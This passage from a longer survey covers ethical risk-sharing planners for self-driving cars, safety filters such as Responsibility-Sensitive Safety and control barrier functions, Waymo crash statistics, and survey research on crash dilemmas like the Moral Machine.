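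The other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. A real cyclist might brake or move over, which could make either planner look better or worse. Because the simulated road users could not react, the team also left the responsibility principle out of the test, so there are no results for the most disputed part of the planner. The equal weights were only an example.

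### Learning to share risk

Li and Okhrin adopted the Munich harm formula and the first three principles, again with equal weights, but left out the responsibility term. Their system, EthicAR, described in the previous section, learns to keep its average risk below a limit. The trained network chooses a speed, a sideways position and a time of up to two seconds to reach them. Conventional control software then plans a smooth path and follows it.

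They also trained a selfish version whose risk cost covered only the car itself. On the 75 test scenes, the average risks were:

| Limit on risk cost | Others, ethical version | Others, selfish version | Car, ethical version | Car, selfish version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.099 | 0.029 | 0.041 |
| 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.157 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.119 | 0.031 | 0.025 |

The ethical version was safer for others at all three limits. At the two stricter limits it was also safer for the car, so protecting other people need not put the passengers at greater risk. One test scene suggests why. The car had right of way on a main road when another driver turned right into its path. EthicAR slowed down and let the other car in. The standard version, which had no risk cost, kept up its speed and crashed.

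The differences between the ethical and selfish versions are less certain than they appear from the averages alone. At the strictest limit, the ethical version lowered the risk to others by 0.028, but individual results varied by about 0.07 around each average. At the loosest limit, the selfish version protected its own car better.

EthicAR's collision probabilities also differ from the Munich planner's. The software first checks whether the outlines of the car and the other road user would overlap if both followed their expected paths. If they would not, it sets the probability to zero. If they would, it calculates:

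p = e^(−D²/2)

D is the distance between the car's planned position and the other road user's expected position, measured in standard deviations of the prediction. At one standard deviation, p is 61%, and at two it is 14%.

The overlap check saves a lot of computing, but it leaves near misses out of the calculated risk. If the software predicts that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb, driving close to her adds nothing to that risk, even if she might well step out. The Munich planner would count some risk, because its distribution extends beyond her most likely position. In addition, EthicAR calculated the risks to pedestrians and cyclists from their recorded future movements, with random noise added. A real car would have to predict those movements.

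### Risk from another person's viewpoint

When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its planner may calculate a low risk even though the other driver doesn't know the car is there. Tolksdorf and colleagues wanted planners to account for such differences in what road users know. They criticised the Munich planner for estimating risk only from its own car's viewpoint and for ignoring differences in both severity and uncertainty. This is only partly right, because the Munich harm formula does give a cyclist and a car different harms from the same collision, but the planner has no estimate of what the cyclist knows about the car.

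Their planner calculates each collision risk twice. For the car's own viewpoint, it uses the car's uncertainty about the other road user. For the other's viewpoint, it assumes that this person expects the car to follow its planned path, but with some uncertainty. It then averages the two:

collective risk = (average risk from the car's viewpoint + average risk from the others' viewpoints) / 2

In one simulated merge, the planner's decision depended on how uncertain the other drivers were about the car. When their uncertainty was low, the car accelerated into a narrow gap between the first two vehicles. When it was moderate or high, the car slowed down and took a larger gap behind the second vehicle. A car with a planner like this might therefore drive more cautiously near people who may not have noticed it.

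Tolksdorf and colleagues compared the collective planner with an egoistic one, which used only the car's viewpoint, and an altruistic one, which used only other road users' viewpoints. The collective planner achieved the gains for other road users reported in the previous section with little loss of distance travelled. At the T-junction, it covered about 1% less distance on average than the egoistic planner. The altruistic planner gave the worst overall result, because it put its own car at significant risk without consistently making other people much safer than the collective planner did. This result counts against giving other people's safety absolute priority over the passengers'.

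Of the 683 scenarios, 547 were versions of a single T-junction, and only 65 came from recorded traffic, all on one American highway. The planner could not find out what other people knew. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty by hand at three levels, because models that predict it are still at an early stage. They measured risk costs, distances and deviations from the route, but not crashes. The other simulated road users never reacted, so their surprise could not cause a collision, though it can on a real road.

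### Computing time

None of the three papers reports a computing time or a test in a real vehicle, so it is unclear whether these planners could decide quickly enough in an emergency. The number of calculations grows quickly. With 50 trajectories, ten other road users and 20 moments in each two-second plan, the Munich planner would need to calculate 10,000 collision probabilities before it could choose a trajectory.

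All three teams used approximations to save computing time. Geisslinger did not calculate exactly which positions would amount to a collision and kept the harm model simple. Tolksdorf and colleagues calculated risk on a fixed grid of points. When the uncertainty about another vehicle's position was very small, that position could fall between the points, and the calculated risk would be zero even in a collision. They prevented this by setting a minimum uncertainty.

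EthicAR may be faster because it uses the risk calculation only in training. On the road, the trained network would make a decision directly from the positions and speeds of nearby road users. But it would have no risk estimate to check that decision against, and investigators would have none to examine after a crash. The Munich planner, by contrast, calculates a risk estimate for every person on every trajectory.

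## Safe distances and filters that override the planner

Engineers can add a safety filter to a planner, whether the planner calculates risks or relies on a trained network. The filter is a much simpler component that tests each planned action against a fixed condition and changes any action that fails. Safety takes priority, whatever weight the planner gives to speed or comfort, because commands must go through the filter before they reach the brakes and steering.

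### A following distance that a computer can check

The best-known condition of this kind for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases RSS on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. Drivers who prepared for the worst that anyone could do could not drive at all, so they assume that other people's behaviour has limits, and RSS expresses those assumptions as numbers.

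Suppose one car follows another in the same lane. RSS assumes that the leader may suddenly brake at a rate of up to B. During its response time ρ, the follower may still be accelerating at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops. If the follower's speed is v₁ and the leader's is v₂, the minimum safe distance is:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/2b − v₂²/2B

The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the leader's. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. For two cars at 15 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², braking of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader:

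d = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06 = 25.7 metres

That is about 1.7 seconds of travel, so the simulated driver described earlier, who followed 1.5 seconds behind at the same speed, would have been too close.

When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS classes the situation as dangerous. After the response time, the following car must brake at a rate of at least b until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. A stopped car must not start while the gap is unsafe.

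Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car which always responds this way never hits the car in front, if the assumptions hold. Before any crash, the gap must first shrink to the minimum safe distance, which by definition leaves room to stop. The follower therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for movement along a lane, using KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems.

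The check is quick because the car checks against one other vehicle at a time. It calculates the maximum acceleration that each vehicle allows and keeps to the lowest. With ten vehicles nearby, that takes ten short calculations along the lane, whereas the Munich planner might need to calculate 10,000 collision probabilities. A complete check takes longer because the full model also covers sideways movement, junctions, pedestrians and hidden areas, but it still works pair by pair.

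### The assumptions behind the distance

The minimum distance depends heavily on the values that designers choose. Changing one value at a time in the example gives:

| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Original values | 25.7 m |
| Leader can brake at 10 m/s² | 28.5 m |
| Leader can stop instantly | 39.8 m |
| Follower takes 1.4 s to respond | 48.5 m |
| Follower can brake at 8 m/s² | 9.7 m |

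The follower cannot determine how well the leader's brakes work. If the leader brakes at 10 m/s² when the designers assumed 8, and the follower does only the minimum that RSS requires, the follower hits the leader at about 4.7 m/s (11 mph). Designers could prevent this by assuming stronger brakes, but that would require wider gaps, which slow traffic down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the assumed values, because these values determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. Choosing them, like choosing the thresholds in a lexicographic order, means deciding how much risk to accept.

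The proof also assumes that the car knows where everyone is and how fast they are moving. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so a filter using the same data might also have missed her movement towards the car's lane. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites work on a version that accounts for uncertain perception.

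### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

RSS does not promise that a car will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing to stop its neighbours from driving into it, and the only way to avoid such positions is to stay parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore set a narrower goal, that the car should never cause a crash. They summarised the model in five rules:

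- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on right of way when someone else fails to give it.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

If everybody followed these rules and stayed within the assumed limits, nobody would crash. On a real road, someone will break them.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) connects RSS to machine ethics by treating it as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. The permission allows a car to proceed when the only danger comes from someone else behaving unreasonably, even if a more cautious driver would have waited.

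In Goodall's crosswalk case, a car is stopped for a pedestrian when a distracted driver approaches from behind. To minimise total harm, the car would stay put and shield the pedestrian. If it moved and the pedestrian were hit, the distracted driver would be to blame under RSS. The fifth RSS rule, which requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, might therefore even require the car to move out of the way if read literally.

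The same problem arises when a child runs out from behind a parked van. To set a careful speed for the car, designers have to assume a maximum speed for a child it can't see. If the child runs faster than that, the car can follow the rules and still injure the child just as severely. Rules based on blame are useful because they give courts something to test and let cars move in dense traffic. But if designers make cars avoid only the collisions they would be blamed for, people who make mistakes lose most of their protection.

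### Control barrier functions

A robot arm working near a person can use a filter based on a control barrier function. This is a formula that gives a positive number when the robot is in a safe state and zero at the edge of safety. If the arm must stay 0.5 metres from the person and is now at distance d, a suitable function is:

h = d − 0.5

A filter that acted only when h reached zero would be too late, because the arm would still be moving. The filter instead limits how quickly h may fall:

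rate of change of h ≥ −αh

With α set to 2 per second and a person standing still, the arm may approach at no more than 2 × (d − 0.5) metres per second. At a distance of 0.8 metres, the limit is 0.6 m/s, so the filter reduces a planner command of 1.0 m/s to 0.6 but leaves a command of 0.4 unchanged. At 0.6 metres the limit is 0.2 m/s, and at 0.5 metres it is zero. An arm that started at 0.8 metres and always moved at the limit would be 0.54 metres away after one second and would never quite reach 0.5.

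For an arm with several joints, the filter looks for the command closest to the planner's that satisfies the condition. This optimisation problem is usually small enough to solve within milliseconds, so the filter can run many times a second.

The guarantee holds only if the arm can brake as fast as the limit requires. An arm approaching at 1.0 m/s meets the limit 1 metre from the person and must then brake at 2 m/s². Raising α to 5 lets it keep its speed until 0.7 metres, but it must then brake at 5 m/s². The sensors must also be accurate, because if they overestimate the distance by 10 centimetres, the arm can come within 40 centimetres of the person.

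The condition limits how fast the gap closes, whether the arm, the person or both are moving. If the person walks towards the arm at 0.5 m/s, the arm may approach at no more than 0.1 m/s from 0.8 metres, and at 0.7 metres it has to back away. If someone reaches in at 2 m/s from 0.8 metres away, the arm would have to retreat at 1.4 m/s, which it may be unable to do. Where a job involves touching people, designers need limits on contact force instead of a minimum distance.

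### Trajectories with a way out

A single distance describes danger poorly at a junction, where people can approach from several directions. Christian Pek and co-authors at the Technical University of Munich developed a filter that checks whole trajectories while the car is driving. In each cycle, the software takes the planner's proposed trajectory and works out every place that other road users could lawfully reach in the meantime. It also looks for a fail-safe trajectory, which branches off from the planned one and brings the car to a safe state, such as a stop in its own lane. The car follows the next part of the plan only if that part and its fail-safe continuation both avoid all those places.

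If the check fails or the computer does not finish in time, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory it verified in the previous cycle. A missed deadline leads to an unnecessary stop rather than an unchecked manoeuvre. This handles limited computing time better than making the planner faster, because it still works when the planner is slow.

The method counts every lawful position as possible, however unlikely, and without some limit those positions would soon fill the road. A pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s in any direction could be anywhere in an area of 28 square metres after one second and 113 square metres after two. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes how Althoff and colleagues, whose work Pek's builds on, kept these areas manageable by leaving out behaviour that would make the other person solely responsible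 for a crash. According to the same paper, the resulting guarantee lasts one or two seconds and is again that the car will not cause a collision.

If a pedestrian crosses where the law forbids it, the calculation might therefore not include her until she steps into the road. The software can then add her possible movements, but the car may already be too close to stop.

### Emergency braking and steering

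Many ordinary cars already have a simple filter, automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the system predicts a crash and the driver has not responded. According to Waymo, it roughly halves crashes in which the equipped car runs into the one ahead, which make up about a quarter of all crashes. *Vision Zero* (2019) proposed using the RSS distances to brake earlier and more gently for human drivers. The proposal guarantees safety only when everyone on the road complies with RSS.

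At higher speeds, a car needs less distance to steer round a person than to stop. Suppose it has to move 0.8 metres sideways and can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s². That takes about 0.57 seconds at any speed, while the braking distance rises with the square of the speed. Leaving out delays, and with braking at 7 m/s²:

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to steer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 3.2 m | 3.8 m |
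| 25 mph | 8.9 m | 6.3 m |
| 40 mph | 22.8 m | 10.1 m |

In *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering* (2026), Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues describe a test vehicle they built that can brake or steer to avoid a pedestrian. They designed it for the four most common scenarios in German data on serious pedestrian crashes. Those scenarios accounted for 75.4% of 1,541 pedestrians killed or severely injured. In normal driving, the system steers while a human operates the pedals. When it predicts a collision, it generates sets of braking and steering trajectories and follows the one with the lowest estimated risk. If it cannot avoid the pedestrian, steering may still turn a frontal impact into contact with the side of the car.

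In real-world tests, Tolksdorf and colleagues found that steering could avoid some collisions that emergency braking could not. They also reported that their algorithms ran fast enough for time-critical situations. This has not yet been shown on a road for any of the three planners in the previous section.

The vehicle may steer only within its own lane, in line with regulations, and the designers limited how fast it can turn so that a human could regain control after a malfunction. These limits sometimes stop it from using an empty lane to avoid a pedestrian. But any component that can override the planner can also do so by mistake, and a swerve to avoid a shadow could send the car into a cyclist. Uber delayed its emergency braking for a second to avoid false alarms, which risked braking too late for a real hazard.

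### When no safe action remains

The guarantees of RSS, control barrier functions and fail-safe trajectories all depend on the robot starting in a safe situation. If a child steps out within the car's stopping distance, the RSS proof no longer applies, though the rules still require the car to brake.

A control barrier function can give the computer a problem with no solution. Designers can add a slack variable, as Gerdes and Thornton did for planners, so that the robot breaks the limit by as little as possible. They can also make the robot stop, but stopping isn't always safe, because an arm that freezes while pressing someone against a table keeps them trapped.

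A car on a fail-safe trajectory ends at a standstill, but stopping keeps the car free of blame more reliably than it prevents injury. In Schumann and colleagues' study, simulated drivers who braked early and stopped in an oncoming car's path usually got hit. The emergency steering system avoids this problem by comparing risks, so it always has an action to carry out. However, this is the kind of calculation that the other filters were meant to replace, and it still requires deciding whose risk counts.

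### The crash record of driverless cars

Companies do not appear to publish crash rates for their cars with and without a safety filter, so outsiders can use public data to evaluate only the complete system. Nearly all of that data comes from Waymo, because no other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate.

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its injury crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals below come from a standard Poisson calculation that treats the human figure as exact:

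| Injury crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

Across all crash types, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo's *New Study*, which summarises a peer-reviewed paper covering the first 56.7 million miles, reported similar reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists.

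The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the reports of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

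This study is much less conclusive about people outside a vehicle. Waymo had one crash with a pedestrian, a rate 0.24 times the human one, with an interval from 0.03 to 1.69. It had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Neither rate differs significantly from the human rate.

Small numbers only partly explain the disagreement about cyclists. By Waymo's figures, its rate is about 0.14 times the human rate, which is below the entire IIHS interval. The larger difference is in the human benchmarks. Waymo's benchmark is 0.24 injury crashes with cyclists per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 0.05 reported crashes of any severity.

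Two of Waymo's adjustments raise its benchmark. The company allows for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. In Phoenix, Waymo's benchmark for all injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.33, a gap that the first adjustment is enough to explain. In San Francisco, the benchmarks are 6.71 and 1.27. Most of that gap probably reflects location, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs.

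Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, since a car that works in crowded neighbourhoods meets more pedestrians and cyclists than one in the suburbs, but its result for cyclists depends on those adjustments. At the unadjusted IIHS rates, human drivers would have had about 23 crashes with pedestrians and 14 with cyclists over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 7 with pedestrians and 9 with cyclists. The difference for pedestrians is still clear, but the difference for cyclists could be due to chance, so the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians is stronger than the evidence for cyclists. Waymo publishes the mileage and crash data behind its adjustments, so other researchers can test them.

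### Criticism of the comparison

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that dashboards of overall figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures. Waymo's school-bus violations are an example, because a car can illegally pass a bus many times without adding to the crash rate.

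The same article reports an objection that the comparison with average human drivers might mostly show the value of modern emergency braking, since some of those drivers have old cars. Insurance data weaken this objection. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on that comparison, so it isn't independent.

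The average human crash rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argued that being safer than this group is an unacceptable standard. Teoh and colleagues agreed that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a car "safe". Waymo compares its cars with an attentive driver in simulation, but it cannot make that comparison using crash rates because nobody records how many miles people drive attentively.

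Empty cars also make the overall injury figures look better. Nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS studied, so there were fewer people to injure. This cannot explain the results for pedestrians and cyclists, who are outside the car.

Waymo has driven too few miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers, who would have only about six fatal crashes over the same distance at the rate IIHS measured. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that road mileage was a hopeless way to prove safety. They wanted machines to cause a thousandth as many deaths as human drivers, and calculated that showing this would take 30 billion miles, with the count restarting after every software change. Waymo has driven less than 1% of that distance, and its results combine many software versions. Its record supports a claim about injuries in the cities where it has operated,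 but falls far short of the certainty that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted.

The findings may not apply to other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that reports crashes. However, it cannot show how often any of them crash. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey said that the current data collection system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

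### Safety without explicit moral reasoning

The types of crash that Waymo's cars avoid suggest how it achieves its results. IIHS found that the cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into them from behind 40% less often, but that difference was not statistically significant. These two results are what one would expect from a car that follows the rules and avoids blame.

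At intersections, though, Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes, and it attributes much of this to detecting and responding to drivers who run red lights. A car designed only to avoid blame could have kept going on green. Waymo's cars therefore prevent many crashes that would have been someone else's fault. In explaining these results, the company mentions speed limits, constant attention and quick responses, but not moral reasoning.

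In Moor's terms, these are the achievements of an implicit ethical agent. They suggest that good detection and cautious reflexes can prevent most injuries without a program that weighs one person's interests against another's. However, Waymo has not published its planner's cost function, so outsiders can't tell what priorities it already contains. Crash totals also don't show whether the remaining risk is shared fairly, or what a car does when it can no longer avoid hurting someone. There were only seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles, so there are very few cases to study.

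## Crash dilemmas and learning from human judgements

Real cases are so rare that most research on whom a car should protect uses imagined ones. In a crash dilemma, every action will probably harm someone, and the choice decides whom. The usual model is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where five people are working or steer onto a track where one person is. Most people think he should steer, but most object when a judge has an innocent man executed to stop a mob from killing five hostages, although one person again dies instead of five. Foot used such pairs of cases to look for the principle that explains the difference.

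Researchers later replaced the tram with a car that cannot stop in time. This changed the dilemma's purpose, because manufacturers need an answer to a case that philosophers can leave unsettled. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises using the dilemma this way as perhaps the most common misuse of a philosophical thought experiment in artificial intelligence, especially when programmers use dilemmas as benchmarks for "ethical" performance. A benchmark needs correct answers, and nobody has agreed on any for these cases.

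### The conflict over protecting passengers

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

Participants were much less willing to buy such a car. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. They also disliked the idea of a legal requirement. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

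Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma, because each person is safest in a car that protects its passengers while everyone else rides in cars that minimise casualties. A law requiring all automated cars to minimise casualties could solve the problem, but it might lead to more deaths by putting buyers off. Suppose automated cars would prevent 900 deaths a year if everyone used them, and the law would prevent another 40. If the law made more than about 4% of users go back to driving themselves, it would cause more deaths than it prevented.

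These answers are more than a decade old and concern cars that people would own. A robotaxi passenger doesn't choose the software, only whether to ride. The conflict may also be smaller on the road than in the surveys. In Li and Okhrin's simulations, software that took other people's risk into account was also safer for its own car at two of the three risk limits.

### The Moral Machine

In June 2016, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website that presented crash dilemmas as a game. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*, and reported that about 2.3 million people took part.

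In each dilemma, a car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice would normally kill between one and five characters. In one example, the brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside it. Each session had 13 dilemmas, and the software drew 12 of them from about 26 million possibilities.

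The dilemmas varied in nine ways:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or less fit
- high or low social status
- crossing legally or illegally
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

The software mixed these factors at random, so Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of each one averaged over the others. Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared the young in about three out of four choices between young and old characters, a difference of 49 percentage points in the chance of survival. Preferences for women, fit people and people of high status were weaker but still clear.

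Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster (which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia) and stronger in the Southern cluster (which includes Latin America and France). People in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. A planner that gave less weight to the risk to rule-breakers, as the Munich team proposed, would therefore fit public opinion better in some countries than in others.

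The website's users chose to take part, and a huge sample doesn't correct for that. Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the results as the final word, though they thought the users resembled likely early adopters of driverless cars.

### How often a car could choose whom to hit

Many critics doubt that such dilemmas can guide designers, because real crashes are uncertain and true dilemmas are rare. The philosophers Sven Nyholm, Jilles Smids and Johannes Himmelreich have argued along these lines, as have the psychologist Julian De Freitas and his co-authors. Nyholm and Smids added that car designers and regulators, unlike the tram driver, decide in advance and can consult other people. Awad and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. Their scenarios assumed complete certainty about who each character was and who would die, which they called technologically unrealistic but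 necessary to keep the project manageable.

The physics of braking also suggests that dilemmas are rare at low speeds. Unless its brakes fail, a car can choose whom to hit only when it is too close to stop but still far enough away to steer. The previous section gave the distances needed to stop at 7 m/s² and to move 0.8 metres sideways. The difference between them is the stretch of road in which the car has such a choice:

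| Speed | Can steer but not stop | Time to cover that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | Never | None |
| 25 mph | 2.6 m | 0.23 s |
| 40 mph | 12.7 m | 0.71 s |

A dilemma arises at 25 mph only if someone comes into view within that 2.6-metre stretch while somebody else is standing where the car would swerve. In both the Tempe and Santa Monica crashes, the car had one person in front of it and needed to brake, so neither was a dilemma of this kind.

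Awad and colleagues argued that somebody must decide beforehand what the car will do in a crash dilemma, however rare such dilemmas are. That is true, but a special rule for them could do more harm than good if the car sometimes applied it by mistake.

A better defence is that rare dilemmas show how cars divide risk in ordinary driving. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) discusses "statistical trolleys", the idea of treating many repetitions of a traffic situation as one large dilemma. Suppose cars pass between a lorry and a cyclist a million times. If they keep to the middle, they hit four lorries and four cyclists. If they keep 20 centimetres further from the lorry, they hit two lorries and seven cyclists. Whoever programmed the second position has accepted three more collisions with cyclists to avoid two with lorries, even though no single pass requires a choice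 of victim.

Krügel and Uhl thought this comparison left out the trade-off between how likely a collision is and how severe it would be. Probability can complicate even the principle of saving the most lives. A utilitarian clearly prefers one certain death to two, but the choice is less clear between a one-in-two chance that one person dies and a one-in-three chance that two people die. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.5 compared with 0.67), but Krügel and Uhl point out that utilitarianism doesn't require people to judge risks by expected values.

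### Forced choices and equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine could not properly measure a wish for equality because it made users choose one group over the other. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars. Some had to choose between two groups, while the rest could also choose to treat both equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

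In a further survey, Bigman and Gray asked people which of two cars they would allow on the road. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger, while the other also used age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the survey's wording. The first two options mentioned killing, but the third mentioned only treating lives "equally". A car that did so could also be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in another survey, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, although 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

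In unpublished data from Awad and colleagues, 585,531 Moral Machine users set a slider for each factor, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. These users still favoured the young, larger groups and people crossing legally, but no longer favoured people of high status. The preference for high status in the original results therefore probably did not reflect what users wanted cars to do. However, each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, which may have influenced where the user left it.

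A car that treats people equally still needs a rule for what to do. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) distinguishes impartiality, which means ignoring personal characteristics, from this decision rule. The car could choose at random, alternate between groups or stay on course. Suppose it will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. Staying on course is impartial but kills both. Choosing at random between left and right is also impartial and saves one.

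Paulo and colleagues tested three impartial decision rules on 102 people. Participants chose impartiality 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. They chose it in 90% of the dilemmas about gender and 74% of those about status, but only 41% of those about age. Forced choices therefore don't fully explain the preference for saving children, though this sample was small.

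The preference for staying on course may extend to uncertain situations. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* describes a survey by Björn Meder, Nadine Fleischhut and Nina-Carolin Krumnau, who reported that people preferred default actions when making moral judgements under risk.

### Whether approval makes a rule right

People's preferences can be wrong even when they are measured accurately. Bigman and Gray imagined a version of the Moral Machine that made people choose whether to spare black or white pedestrians. The answers might reveal racial bias, but that would not mean people wanted racially biased cars on the road. Germany's ethics commission rejected distinctions by age in its 2017 guidelines, though the Moral Machine later found a strong preference for sparing children.

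Awad and colleagues argued that people may refuse to use cars whose rules they reject, and that a government that gives children no special protection should be ready to explain why. They did not claim that policymakers should simply follow public opinion. Their argument is a good reason to use surveys to find out which rules policymakers will need to defend, but it doesn't justify choosing the rules by survey.

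Krügel and Uhl give public judgements a larger role. They draw on contract theories, which hold that imposing a risk on people is justified only if they have agreed to it. On this view, training a driving program on the judgements of a representative sample might count as a form of collective consent. But an average can hide serious disagreement, and the cyclists who get less room may be among those outvoted.

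### Judgements about ordinary risk

Krügel and Uhl asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users. Each participant saw one of 29 situations and could move the car to any of 99 positions. The overall chance of a collision was very small, but it rose exponentially as the car moved from the middle towards either side. Any collision would kill everyone involved, but the car could not hit both road users.

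Participants moved the car from the middle, away from the vehicle with more passengers. They thus accepted a higher chance of a crash in return for a less deadly one. With five people on one side and one on the other, Krügel and Uhl's regression estimates the average distance from the fuller car at about 61 on the scale, where the middle is about 50.

When participants imagined riding in the self-driving car themselves, their average distance from the fuller car was about 58, not significantly different from the earlier result. Because any move from the middle raised their own risk, this seems to conflict with Bonnefon and colleagues' finding that people want a car that protects them no matter what. In a follow-up study, 92% of participants knew that the middle was safest for them, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

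Krügel and Uhl suggested that people are more willing to take a small risk to save others than to accept certain death. For example, someone may enter a burning building to save a child if there is a good chance of getting out. Participants had nothing at stake, so Krügel and Uhl recommended repeating the study with people who would lose money if their car crashed.

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, also found that risk affected people's choices. In four experiments, most participants programmed their car to save five pedestrians instead of the driver, but their choices depended on the perceived risk of injury. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, later studied nearly 11,000 people in eight countries and found strikingly similar preferences about risk. If other researchers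 confirm this, countries may find it easier to agree on how cars should share everyday risk than on whom they should save in a dilemma.

### Turning judgements into a decision rule

One way to extend people's judgements to new situations is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of actions and say which is better, and software converts their choices into scores using the Bradley-Terry model. If actions A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then:

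P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two actions have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. If raters prefer A to B 75% of the time, their scores differ by about 1.1. If raters also prefer B to C 75% of the time, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two actions.

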